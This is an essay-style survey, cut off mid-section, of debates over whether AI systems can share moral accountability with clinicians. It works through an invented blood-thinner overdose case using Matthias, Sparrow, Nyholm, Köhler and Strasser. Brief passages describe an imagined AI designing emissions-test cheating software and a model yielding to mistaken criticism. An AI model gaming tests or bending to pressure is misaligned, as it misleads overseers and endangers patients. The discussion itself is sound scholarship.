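# Shared accountability between clinicians and AI systems

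## What the view claims and the ideas it rests on

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to read scans, flag patients who are getting worse, and propose diagnoses and drug doses. Usually a clinician decides whether to act on the output. Newer systems, known as agentic AI, carry out several steps towards a goal themselves, such as ordering a test. When a patient is harmed after such a decision, people disagree about who is responsible. One answer, the shared-accountability view, is that an AI system with some agency bears part of the responsibility for the clinical act, but only jointly with a human agent.

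In an invented case, an elderly woman in hospital needs a blood thinner, a drug that prevents clots. Her kidneys clear the drug from her body, but their function has been falling for three days. An AI system receives her latest laboratory result but gives it too little weight, so it proposes too high a dose. The doctor signs the order, and two days later the patient bleeds into her stomach.

The case has three variants. In variant A, the doctor's screen shows the laboratory result next to the proposed dose. In variant B, the result goes straight from the laboratory to the system, and the screen shows only the dose. In variant C, the system places the order itself without anyone's signature, while the doctor supervises from a distance, with a running list of the ward's orders and the power to cancel any of them.

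### What "responsible" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from people using "responsibility" in different senses. Porter, Ryan and colleagues separate causal, role, legal and moral responsibility in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), adapting a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility is the loosest sense of responsibility. A party has it if it was a cause of the outcome, even a minor one. The test that Porter and colleagues recommend asks whether something was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. In variant A, the remaining conditions would not produce the bleed if either the system's proposed dose or the doctor's signature were removed, so both parties are causally responsible. Causation is necessary for blame and for legal liability, but it is not sufficient for either.

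Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The system's task was to propose a dose, and the doctor's duty was to check it. Porter and colleagues allow AI systems only tasks, not duties, because the systems are neither moral agents nor legal persons. They also hold that a role must be one its holder can perform, and give the example of a driver whom a car's makers expect to take over instantly. Variant C raises the same worry, because a hospital that gives one doctor several hundred machine-placed orders to watch has arguably assigned a duty that nobody could carry out.

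Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an act or its outcome. Porter and colleagues split it into two stages. First, the outcome has to be the agent's own doing. Second, the agent has to have fallen short of the care or respect owed to others. If a doctor made every reasonable check and still signed a bad order, signing it was her own doing, but she has not fallen short of the care she owed.

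Accountability means having to answer to someone for an act and face consequences for it. The doctor may have to explain the bleed to the family and to a hospital inquiry even if nobody thinks she did wrong. Authors use the word in different ways. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* uses accountability to mean the ability to explain one's behaviour, and extends it to the "joint system" that a person and an AI agent form. By that definition, a dosing program that printed its reasons would be accountable. The definition seems too weak, since the program would face no consequences at the inquiry.

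Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo a penalty. It can exist without moral fault, as when a hospital pays for the negligence of a doctor it employs. The dosing system cannot be liable, because no legal system recognises AI systems as persons.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible for an act only if they had influence over it (the control condition) and were aware of what they were doing and risking (the knowledge condition). In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) treat the two conditions together as sufficient, and add that ignorance or lack of control excuses people only if they are not to blame for it.

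In variant A the doctor seems to meet both conditions. She could have refused to sign, and the falling kidney function was on her screen. But she could have had the number in front of her without being aware of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. One of its operators testified that she had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and she missed the one that mattered. A doctor who clicks past dozens of alerts in a shift is in much the same position.

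In Variant B, she still has formal control but doesn't know about the newer result. Whether that excuses her depends on the proviso. Her ignorance is partly her own fault if the result was one click away and good practice was to look, but not if the hospital had set up the screen so that she had no reason to suspect a newer result.

In variant C the doctor's control weakens as well, because the order takes effect unless she cancels it. The University of York's *How AI might be throwing moral responsibility in healthcare off balance* (2020) argues that a doctor's ownership of a decision becomes doubtful even in a milder case, where a system only advises an intensive-care doctor to give a patient with sepsis more fluids. It adds that such a system may have less information than the clinician would. The machine can also have more information, as in variant B of the blood-thinner case, where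 the kidney result had reached the machine but not the doctor.

Receiving a value as input is far from being aware of risking a patient's life, so the machine did not meet the knowledge condition any more than the clinician did. Porter and colleagues also deny that AI systems meet the control condition, because such systems cannot choose to act differently.

### The responsibility gap

So there can be a harm for which someone ought to be responsible, although nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the ordinary rule for machines, which is that the operator is responsible for the results when the machine works to specification, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. The operating manual marks the point where responsibility passes to the operator, because it describes what the machine will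 do and so gives her control over it.

This arrangement fails for machines that learn while in use. Their behaviour comes to depend on what they are exposed to after manufacture, so the manufacturer can no longer predict it, and the operator never could. Matthias concludes that blaming either would be unjust. One of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. It was built to avoid missing a cancer and is therefore prone to false alarms. He considers having a human expert check each diagnosis but dismisses the idea in a footnote, because the program was meant for remote places where no expert is available.

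That footnote limits how far his argument applies here. In variants A and B, an expert is available and does sign. His argument also relies on the system learning during operation, so it has less force against a dosing system whose rules stay fixed after a hospital installs it. Variant C is closest to what he had in mind.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a similar impasse by ruling out each candidate for responsibility. He imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who should be put on trial. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its choices trace back to them. The commanding officer did not control those choices either. Sparrow argues that the machine can be responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. He doubts that a machine could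 suffer in a way that would move anyone. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to weaken their commanders' control but not enough to be held responsible for what they do.

Sparrow also recognizes that the problem remains even when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may make the final decision to fire, but if an AI system has sorted the blips on the display into friend and foe, the pilot's decision depends on the system's. The doctor in variant B is in the same position as the pilot.

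Not everyone accepts that medicine has such a gap. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) points out that uncertainty about causes, drugs and prognosis has always been part of the job and has never stopped anyone from assigning responsibility. This is a good reply to an objection based only on AI's unpredictability, but it is weaker against variant B, where the problem was that the doctor lacked a specific fact. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, take a middle position. They argue that AI advice increases the number of parties who could be responsible, and that a gap opens only if institutions manage this spread of responsibility badly.

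### The view in steps

The shared-accountability view would fill the gap by assigning part of the missing accountability to the AI system itself. Its argument has four steps.

1. The AI system has some agency. It pursues a goal in response to its surroundings, which an ordinary tool does not do.
2. Its action is completed only through a human, who signs the order, supervises it or can stop it. The clinical act is therefore something the two do together.
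3. Because the system contributed its agency to that act, it bears a share of the responsibility.
4. It bears this share only as a member of the pair. By itself it would be responsible for nothing.

Anyone who wants to use the view in a hospital must also claim that people can work out how large the share is and act on it.

Of the four steps, the claim that the system has some agency has the widest support. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020) sets undemanding conditions for agency. An agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act when the two do not match. A program that plays the board game Go meets these conditions. A dosing system that tracks a patient's clotting and adjusts the drug to keep clotting within a range, as in variant C, plausibly does too. A program that turns laboratory values into a suggestion once and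 then stops is a more doubtful case, and Köhler warns that not every machine-learning program is an agent. He calls agents that lack the capacities needed for moral responsibility "minimal agents" and includes young children and animals among them.

People increasingly describe medical AI in terms of agency. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) considers the idea that agentic systems could become "teammates" of clinicians. *Beyond the algorithm*, a review of AI ethics in radiology and oncology, objects to such language because words like "assistant" and "ally" suggest a moral status that the systems do not have.

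The claim that the system acts only through and with a human comes from Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017). He argues that automated cars and military robots have agency but exercise it in collaboration with the people who supervise them. Köhler replies that these people use the machine as an instrument. Yet Nyholm does not give the system a share of the responsibility. He holds the human partner responsible, even where the machine does most of the work.

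The view has the least support for its claim that the AI system holds a share of accountability. *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions* (2021) asks whether responsibility should stay entirely with humans, which raises the possibility of sharing it without quite endorsing it. The closest support for the last step, that the share exists only within the pair, is the accountability of the joint system in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*. But that paper also holds each partner separately accountable if it can explain its own actions, whereas the shared-accountability view denies that the machine is separately accountable.

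No text in bioethics appears to defend all four steps, so the view described here combines claims from several authors. Lang and colleagues come closest. They describe a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to a more accurate AI system that calls it benign, and the patient dies. They argue that if the radiologist and the system really worked together, their collaboration is a reason not to place all the blame on him, so it is strange to cite it as the reason for doing so. A defender of the shared-accountability view would assign the rest of the blame to the AI system. Lang and colleagues instead call the system "intrinsically inculpable" and ask clinicians, hospitals and developers (the companies that build, sell and update such systems) to take on the rest voluntarily.

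### Four rival answers

The most familiar rival view is that the clinician alone is responsible. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* defends it on the ground that accountability cannot pass to a system incapable of ethical judgement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 papers, found 27 that dealt with accountability and 13 that agreed that the clinician remains responsible. This view suits variant A. In variant B, however, it holds the doctor responsible for a fact she may have had no way of knowing, and in variant C for an order she did not give. Health workers interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* noticed the second problem, as they expected systems to start acting while professionals went on answering for the results.

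A second group of authors divides responsibility among humans and their institutions. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* holds the designer responsible for how the system performs, the hospital and the physician jointly responsible for using it, and the treating physician responsible for acting on its output. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that software companies should accept a share of the moral responsibility and the costs. One doctor in the British interview study *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* wanted the same, asking how much of the blame for wrong advice "falls on the developers".

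Readers easily mistake this position for the shared-accountability view, because both involve sharing responsibility. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025), for instance, calls for "joint accountability" between groups of healthcare providers. The shared-accountability view is that the AI system itself holds a share, and evidence that humans share responsibility for what the system does doesn't support that claim. If the developer, the hospital and the doctor are together responsible for everything that went wrong with the blood thinner, the system has no share of the responsibility.

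Few authors hold that the AI system is responsible by itself. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) judges it unlikely that any AI technology meets the threshold for individual moral agency, and Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, reserve moral agency for humans, who have the autonomy and sentience that machines lack. The shared-accountability view tries to avoid this objection by setting a lower requirement for the machine. The hardest question for the view is how a system that could bear no responsibility alone comes to bear some by working with a doctor.

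The remaining answer is that nobody is responsible. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society absorbs the loss. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not produce a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem if they did. If nobody is responsible, the patient with the bleed would receive compensation at best and have no one to blame. That may be right in some versions of variant B, but it is much harder to accept in variant A, where the number was on the screen.

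## Whether the clinician and the AI system act together

The shared-accountability view requires that the doctor and the dosing system acted together. If she only used the system, as she might use a blood-pressure cuff, there is no joint act for which it could share accountability. Nyholm and Köhler disagree on this point, but both had mainly cars and weapons in mind, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a hospital ward.

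### Nyholm's argument

Nyholm classifies agents by what they can do and sets aside whether they have an inner life. He describes four kinds of agency, each adding something to the one before. Any of them may be limited to a single domain, such as traffic.

1. Basic agency is the pursuit of a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings. His example, which he takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a robot that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
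2. Principled agency is the pursuit of a goal within rules, as when a footballer tries to score without using his hands.
3. Supervised agency adds an authority who can stop the agent or take over, like a referee.
4. Responsible agency adds the ability to understand criticism of what one has done, and to defend it or change it in the light of principles.

The step from supervised to responsible agency is the largest. A supervised agent has to defer when the authority intervenes, while a responsible agent can reply to criticism and may maintain its position by appealing to a principle the critic also accepts.

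An automated car has only supervised agency. It uses sensors to steer towards a destination, follows traffic rules, and defers to the person in the seat or to the engineers who monitor and update it, but it cannot discuss its reasons.

Nyholm uses the example of a small child, who is in much the same position, to ask whether a supervised agent acts alone or with its supervisor. A child who plays with its toys while its parents watch is acting alone. A child who rakes leaves because a parent told it to, and whose work the parent checks, is gardening together with the parent, even if the child does most of the raking. The two cases differ in whose goal the child is pursuing, since the parents supervise in both.

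Nyholm then applies this test to the car. The car does not decide to go to the grocery store, and it did not choose its own safety standards. Other people set those goals and supervise how the car pursues them, so the car's agency is collaborative. Nyholm thinks this is the only kind of agency the car has, whereas the child can also act on its own.

A dosing system easily passes the same test, since the hospital decides what the drug is for and how thin the patient's blood should be. Oddly, though, a machine counts as a collaborator under this test because it has no goals of its own, which is also what makes it look like a tool.

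Nyholm's main example about responsibility is a bank robbery that an adult initiates and carries out with a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. Nyholm holds the adult responsible. Similarly, he holds a driver who supervises an autopilot responsible for how it drives. Where the manufacturer monitors the car and keeps updating it, he holds the engineers mainly responsible. Where an owner chooses the destination and a company determines how the car gets there, he offers questions for deciding which of them is more responsible but does not decide between them. He expects a real responsibility gap only where people have lost control of a machine, or where a robot appears on a battlefield from nowhere.

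The shared-accountability view accepts Nyholm's premise that human and machine collaborate, but adds that the machine bears a share of the accountability, which he does not conclude. The robbery is an awkward case for this view because the child takes part as fully as anyone could, and the adult still gets the blame. A defender might reply that an older child would deserve some of the blame. That seems right, but the reason is that an older child can understand why robbing a bank is wrong. This ability separates responsible from supervised agency, and Nyholm denies that the car has it.

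### Where clinical systems stand on the ladder

Medical AI systems differ a good deal in how much agency they have. A risk score is a number estimating, for example, how likely a patient is to get worse in the next day. A conversational model is a language model that a clinician can question in ordinary words. Nyholm's definitions apply to these two and to agentic AI roughly as follows.

| Kind of agency | Risk score | Conversational model | Agentic AI that places orders |
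|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Doubtful: it turns values into a number and stops | Yes, within a conversation | Yes, over hours or days |
| Principled | No: it takes no action that rules could restrict | Yes: its developer restricts what it may advise | Yes: dose limits and hospital protocols |
| Supervised | No: a clinician can ignore it, but there is nothing to take over | Yes: the clinician can redirect it or end the exchange | Yes: the clinician can cancel its orders |
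| Responsible | No | Open to dispute | No, unless it can also discuss its reasons |

The last column depends on what "agentic" means, and usage varies. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* reserves "AI agent" for a single system that performs a specific task and "agentic AI" for a coordinated network of such agents that pursues a goal in several steps, while other authors use the terms interchangeably. The paper describes a hypothetical patient with pelvic pain whose care is divided among agents for general practice, radiology, surgery, pathology, scheduling and insurance. It also reports a proposal to describe agency along several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy and planning. A system could be strong in planning but weak in autonomy, for example because a doctor has to approve every step.

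A network of agents makes it harder to say who the doctor is supposed to be acting with. One agent's output is the next one's input, so errors can build up along the chain. Suppose that in variant C one agent reads laboratory results and another sets doses, and the first garbles the kidney result when passing it on. The doctor has dealt with neither agent, so if she has a partner at all, it must be the network as a whole.

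People who work with these systems do not agree on what "agentic" means either. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 developers, researchers and clinicians in the United States between August and December 2025. Developers tended to mean a system that breaks a task into parts and uses software tools to carry them out. Those closer to clinical work meant the automation of a routine with fixed steps. Some interviewees would not call most existing systems agentic, because each did only one thing.

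Nearly all the interviewees said that the systems then in use needed human oversight. One described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implants that send electrical pulses into the brain. The assistant cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect. This arrangement is much closer to variant A than to variant C. A vendor calling a product "agentic" is therefore poor evidence of how much agency it has.

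### Whether a model that gives reasons comes nearer the top

In 2017 Nyholm could take it as obvious that a car cannot discuss its reasons, but conversational models can now do something that looks very much like discussing theirs. Suppose the doctor in variant A had asked such a model for a dose and then objected that the patient's kidney function had been falling for three days. The model might reply that it had given the latest result too little weight, cite the relevant guideline and lower the dose. It would appear to have understood the criticism and changed its action in light of a principle. Since Nyholm defines agency by what an agent can do, he could not dismiss this behavior merely because the model may have no inner life.

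The philosopher Daniel Dennett set a similar standard for Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. *The AI-Stance*, by Strasser and Wilby, quotes his remark that Watson would stop being merely a tool and "become a colleague" if it could ever take a full part in the human practice of giving and weighing reasons.

The reasons a conversational model gives for a dose may have had nothing to do with how it arrived at that dose. This weakens the evidence that the model takes a full part in the decision, but it isn't decisive, because people also make up reasons after the fact. A better test is whether the model resists mistaken criticism. If the doctor insisted that a dangerously high dose was fine, a responsible agent would object and explain why. A model that gives in to bad objections as readily as to good ones is responding to pressure rather than principles. A hospital could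 check this by presenting the model with sound and unsound objections and counting how often it changes its advice in each case.

A model that did well on such a test would still lack the standing that Nyholm associates with responsible agency. Responsible agents owe one another justifications, but the doctor owes the model none and can close the window while it is still responding. Strasser (2024) calls exchanges with language models quasi-social and places them between tool use and full social interaction, partly because they draw on the user's social skills. The user alone therefore produces some of what looks like a discussion between two parties.

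Even so, a conversational model seems closer to responsible agency than Nyholm's car or a system that silently places orders, although the ordering system does much more. Acting on a patient and answering for the action are separate abilities, and a developer can build a machine that has only one of them.

### Köhler's objection

Köhler accepts that current AI systems have supervised agency but denies that this is enough for joint action. Two friends who go for a walk together are acting jointly, but two strangers who happen to walk down a street side by side are not. Philosophers broadly agree that joint action requires a shared intention, which the strangers lack, but they disagree about what it takes to share one.

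On Margaret Gilbert's account, people share an intention only if they commit themselves to each other. Each is then obliged to do their part and has a right to the other's contribution. If one friend walked off without a word, the other would have grounds for complaint. Köhler points out that only moral agents can have obligations, so no machine could share an intention in Gilbert's sense. The small child raking leaves couldn't either, which suggests the account is too strict for some ordinary cases of acting together.

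John Searle holds that each participant in a joint action must have a "we-intention", such as "we intend to go for a walk". He regards we-intentions as a basic biological phenomenon that cannot be broken down into anything simpler, so on his view machines cannot have them. Köhler adds that dropping the biological requirement would not help Nyholm much, because if we-intentions have no simpler components, there is no clear way to find out whether a machine has them.

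Nyholm's argument has the best chance of succeeding on Michael Bratman's account of shared intention, which has weaker requirements. In Köhler's version of that account, two people, Anna and Ben, share an intention to do something if they meet three conditions.

1. Anna intends that they do it, and Ben intends that they do it.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both of these intentions, and by way of plans that fit together.
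3. Both of them know all this, and know that the other knows it.

The plans do not have to be the same. If Anna wants to walk by the river and Ben wants to be home by six, their plans fit together as long as the river path is short enough. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* gives a fuller list of Bratman's conditions, including that each person's intention depends on the other person's intention continuing, and that the two respond to each other as they act, with the shared goal in mind.

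Köhler argues that an automated car can work without meeting any of the three conditions. The passenger intends to use the car to get home, and the car's goal is to reach an address. Neither needs to intend that the two of them drive there, and if the first condition fails, so do the second and third. He expects the same of most AI systems in the near future, because people want a service from them that does not require a shared intention.

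Köhler also considers the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's theory to cases where one party has authority over the other. This extension may suit a machine and its supervisor better, since they are arguably more like a soldier and an officer than like the equals Bratman had in mind. In Shapiro's version, the authority intends the subordinate to build orders into his plans, the subordinate intends to do so, and both know this. Their plans fit together through orders instead of mutual adjustment. But the two must still share an intention, so the car fails Shapiro's test for the same reason it failed Bratman's.

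### The conditions applied to the blood thinner

If we take the joint activity in variant A to be getting the patient onto a safe dose, the doctor intends to treat the patient using the system's proposal. It would be strange for her to intend that she and the software treat the patient. The system's goal, if it has one, is a dose that fits the values it has received, and that goal doesn't involve the doctor. The system would have completed its task even if she had ignored the proposal.

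The other two conditions are not met either. The system has no access to the doctor's plans, so it cannot fit its own plans to hers. If she had planned to stop the drug before an operation, the system would have kept proposing doses. The doctor and the system also cannot have common knowledge of intentions, because the system has no information about what she intends.

The system in variant C comes closer. It pursues its goal over several days, and if the doctor cancels an order, it has to find another way to keep the patient's clotting within range. A developer could make it record why she cancelled the order and ask her before acting when one of her other orders conflicts with its plan. It would then meet a good part of Bratman's second condition and do much of what Shapiro asks of a subordinate.

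The difficulty in variant C is that the doctor may never have looked at this order. She has a general intention that her patients get the right drugs, but no plan for this patient's blood thinner that the system's plan could fit. As the system takes on more of what joint action requires, the doctor contributes less. The best example for a defender of shared accountability would fall between the two variants, with the system keeping track of the doctor's plans and the doctor keeping track of what the system is doing for each patient.

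*Acting with AI* (2026) applies Bratman's conditions to agentic systems to work out who should be liable for harm. It concludes that current systems cannot form we-intentions, make commitments or have common knowledge with their users, but that they create a "functional illusion" of doing so. The user believes they share a plan, while the system runs a computation that may not serve her goals. This illusion could be dangerous on a ward. A doctor who thinks of the system as a colleague may assume that it has considered the patient's kidneys, as a colleague would have, and skip her own check. If so, the appearance of acting together is a reason to scrutinize whoever designed the system to seem like a colleague, but not to hold the system responsible.

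### The trained dog

If the doctor and the system do not act together, something else has to explain how people can be responsible for what the system does. Köhler's explanation is that people use such systems as instruments, even though the systems are also agents. People have long used animals in this way, such as dogs to find drugs and horses to carry riders.

Existing standards require whoever breeds and trains a police dog to train it well enough for the job, make sure the handler can control it, and warn the handler of the dangers. The handler has to know the risks and keep the dog from harming bystanders. If the dog attacks a passer-by, the people who fell short of these standards are responsible. Köhler would hold AI developers and users to stricter standards than dog trainers and handlers, because they have more control over their machines than anyone has over a dog.

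He sees no moral difference between using a dog and using an unpredictable machine that is not an agent, if each exposes a bystander to the same five per cent risk of harm. If he is right, whether the instrument is an agent has no bearing on who is responsible. This argument threatens the shared-accountability view more than the failure of Bratman's conditions does, because the view starts from the claim that the system's agency sets it apart from an ordinary tool.

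Köhler also answers Matthias's worry that nobody can foresee what a learning machine will do. Sometimes prediction is impossible, as with a chess program that plays better than any human. That is harmless in chess, but someone who sends out an armed robot knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable is reckless, and therefore responsible. In other cases the machine is reliable but a small risk remains. If everyone took proper care and the risk was low enough, any resulting harm is an accident for which nobody is responsible, which Köhler does not regard as a responsibility gap.

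The account fits the blood thinner case well. The developer corresponds to the trainer and should have made sure the system could handle patients with failing kidneys. In variant A, the doctor is the handler, and she ignored a warning sign on her own screen. In variant B, the hospital or the developer gave her a tool whose weakness she could not see. In variant C, it matters whether one person could reasonably monitor so many orders, much as it would matter how many dogs a handler had let off the lead.

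Köhler reinterprets the bank robbery too. He suggests that the adult is responsible because he uses the child as an instrument. Köhler concedes that this case is messier than those with machines, since a child has its own goals and interests.

He shows that supervised agency does not guarantee joint action, but this leaves open the possibility that some supervised machines do act jointly. He says only that most AI systems are unlikely to have the capacities for it. He also defines intentions by the role they play in producing behaviour, so his theory allows a machine to have an intention about what it and a doctor will do. And using something need not exclude working with it. A shepherd uses his dog, but the two respond to each other, and most people would say that they work together, though few would say that the dog is partly responsible for a lost sheep.

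Several authors offer ways to resist Köhler's conclusion. Some lower the requirements for acting together. If their arguments succeed, the machine could hold a share of the accountability. Others show how much people and machines depend on each other, which is different from showing that they act together.

### Joint action with lower requirements

Strasser and Wilby argue that the usual theories are too demanding. Donald Davidson, for example, held that an agent can act intentionally only if it has a whole web of connected beliefs. Someone who intends to pour a cup of coffee must believe that coffee is a liquid, that liquids can be poured, and so on. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals take part in joint activities without such a web. They add that Davidson's sharp line between agents and non-agents makes it hard to see how a child could gradually become an agent. They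 also argue, against Searle, that biology may be only one of several ways to realise agency.

Strasser and Wilby propose a minimal and asymmetric form of joint action, in which the machine has to meet less demanding conditions than the human. They raise a problem for their own proposal. Bratman holds that partners in a truly collaborative activity must both intend its end. Two cooks making a hollandaise sauce are not really collaborating if one of them is doing it at gunpoint. Strasser and Wilby accept that machines do not choose or reconsider their ends. A machine may be so expert in the means that the human leaves those to it entirely, but they describe it as "completely silent" on ends. They recommend treating the machine as fully rational about means and not rational at all about ends.

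Evidence that toddlers can act jointly therefore does not carry over to the machine. A toddler who helps to build a tower wants the tower but lacks many concepts, while the machine has the concepts but does not want the outcome. Conversational models are a harder case because they can discuss ends, such as whether a patient would rather risk a clot than a bleed, although the patient and the doctor make the choice.

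Strasser and Wilby think their approach allows a human and a machine to share moral responsibility within a limited domain. They note that the partner who causes the fatal mistake in a joint action is not always morally responsible for it, and give the example of a parent and child. Showing that the machine was a partner would therefore not settle whether it shares moral responsibility.

Strasser's *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions* uses the degree of human control to decide which machines can take part in joint action. A machine under complete human control is a tool, so there is no joint action. If a human can do nothing after starting the machine, there is no joint action either, because the human contributes too little. In between are "on-the-loop" systems, where both the human and the machine can intervene and influence the outcome. Strasser regards interactions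 with these systems as a new kind of social interaction, in which it makes sense to ask how responsibility is divided.

Strasser illustrates the idea with a driving lesson. Learner and instructor drive the car together, and the instructor takes over when the situation becomes too difficult. She asks what would change if an assistance system replaced the instructor. The system would be more skilled than the learner and able to intervene, which would be grounds for assigning a human instructor more of the responsibility. Under current practice, however, people would still hold only humans responsible or conclude that there is a responsibility gap. Strasser takes this as a reason to reconsider the practice, but it could equally be a sign that being responsible requires other abilities besides skill and control.

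Her position supports the shared-accountability view in medicine less than it seems to. She classes advice from an expert system as a special case of tool use, because the human makes the final decision and the system has no obvious way to intervene. This covers variants A and B, where the system only proposes a dose. She allows for cases between tool use and social interaction, where the user has decided in advance to give the system's advice some authority, but she still attributes the system's influence to that decision.

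On Strasser's account, only variant C could count as joint action, and only while the doctor is really able to intervene. If the list of orders grows too long for the doctor to read, the system runs without her and they are no longer acting jointly. Strasser also raises the difficulty that the machine seems to be a social agent only during the interaction, and becomes a tool again when someone switches it off. By the time the hospital investigates the bleed, there may be no social agent left to hold to account.

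A more ambitious proposal is to treat the human and the machine as a single agent. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) argues that such a pair can be a genuine collective agent without shared consciousness. The two must have aligned goals, complementary functions and a stable pattern of interaction. A radiologist who has read scans with the same system for years might meet these conditions with it, but a doctor on her first night shift with an unfamiliar dosing program would not. If the pair is an agent, it is natural to conclude that the pair is responsible for what it does, but a separate argument would be needed to establish how much of that responsibility belongs to the machine.

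### Dependence without a share

Some accounts of agency build on the fact that a human and a machine together can produce results that neither could produce alone. *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (Kropp and Renner, 2026) discusses one such account, by Johnson and Verdicchio, which distinguishes three kinds of agency. An artefact has causal agency because it makes things happen. Humans also have intentional agency. Triadic agency belongs to a user, a designer and an artefact taken together.

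Johnson and Verdicchio's main example is the Volkswagen emissions fraud. Managers wanted a diesel car that would pass the American emissions test, and engineers wrote software that detected when the test was running and reduced emissions only then. The fraud required the managers, the engineers and the software, but only the managers and engineers had intentions, so only they can be responsible.

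Johnson and Verdicchio apply the same reasoning to an imagined AI system that designs the cheating software by itself. They assign responsibility to the people who built the system, or who gave it the goal without setting proper limits. They see responsibility as a way of getting people to behave better, so they place it with those who can prevent the next harm. In the case of the blood thinner, the triad is the hospital that bought the dosing system, the developer and the system itself. All three contributed to the bleed, but the system bears no responsibility.

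Kropp, a sociologist, and Renner, a child psychiatrist, think this account draws too firm a line between people and machines. They object that humans often behave automatically, and that neuroscientists might not accept Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that computation and intention are different in kind. They use the term "co-agency" for their own view that the ability to act arises from the relations between people, devices and institutions.

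They develop the idea through Noah, a composite case based on two research projects. Noah was in kindergarten when the COVID-19 pandemic began, and he learned to wash his hands to protect his family. Over the following years the habit became a compulsion. He demanded a spotless sink and his own soap, and later insisted that his father use a different sink. When he finally got a place in therapy, the family was offered a trial of a wristband that measures skin conductance and heart rate variability. It gives him a gentle signal when his stress rises, so that he can use what he has learned in therapy before the urge to wash takes over. The therapists see him for only 45 minutes a week and hope the wristband will help between sessions.

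In this case the boy acts automatically, while the device may adjust its own thresholds as it collects data. The wristband also influences what the people around it want. Noah's family may learn from its signals which situations upset him and begin to avoid them. His therapists would regard this as a setback, since avoidance strengthens the fear. Kropp and Renner conclude that using the device partly shapes the goals of the therapy, and that none of the parties can be understood separately from the others.

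They do not infer that the wristband is responsible for anything. They argue that people cannot readily delegate responsibility to AI components because humans can deliberately change technology, whereas technology cannot change itself. That last claim is in tension with their description of a device that adapts its thresholds. Their stronger reason is that someone other than the AI system authorised its use.

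The comparison between Noah and the wristband would not support assigning the machine a share of responsibility in any case. Noah's compulsion is a reason to hold him less responsible for the washing, but it does not make the wristband more responsible. Similarly, when the doctor signs an order out of habit after dozens of routine ones, her signature may be nearly as automatic as the system's proposal. That is a reason to hold her less responsible, but it does not add to the system's responsibility.

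Kropp and Renner hold that responsibility arises in the network as a whole, and that it is ineffective to assign it to individual components or to fix in advance how it divides between human, organisational and technical factors. If they are right, a hospital could not work out the dosing system's share of responsibility for the bleed by subtracting the doctor's share from the total.

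## Whether a machine can bear any share of moral responsibility

Even if the doctor and the dosing system in variant C do act together, the shared-accountability view still needs the premise that everyone who takes part in a joint act bears some of the responsibility for it. Strasser comes close to this premise in *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, where she calls it uncontroversial that social agents who act jointly share responsibility. But in Nyholm's bank robbery example, the child holds the gun and does most of the work, and the adult still gets the blame. Taking part in a joint act does not make a participant responsible if it is incapable of being responsible for anything.

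According to *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, machines might have the right kind of control over their actions and the right kind of knowledge of them, and still not qualify as moral agents. Critics disagree about what machines lack, which matters because later machines might acquire some of the missing abilities but not others.

### Awareness of one's own decisions

Verdicchio and Perin start from an account of human responsibility that does not require choices to be uncaused. On their account, people are responsible if they decide in the normal way, which includes being open to influence by rules and the threat of sanctions. They recognize that this requirement alone might allow machines to be responsible, since a robot can act without being forced by anything outside it. They therefore add a second requirement, which gives the following argument.

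1. An agent is morally responsible only if it can decide in the normal way and is also aware of this ability, so that it can recognise an act as its own.
2. An AI system has no such awareness, however autonomous it is.
3. Therefore no AI system is morally responsible.

Verdicchio and Perin require awareness because of the purpose of blame. Sanctions motivate people to behave lawfully only if they convey that the offender committed the act and should have acted otherwise, and a machine could not understand that message. Verdicchio and Perin also think that nobody else would regard the harm as the machine's own doing.

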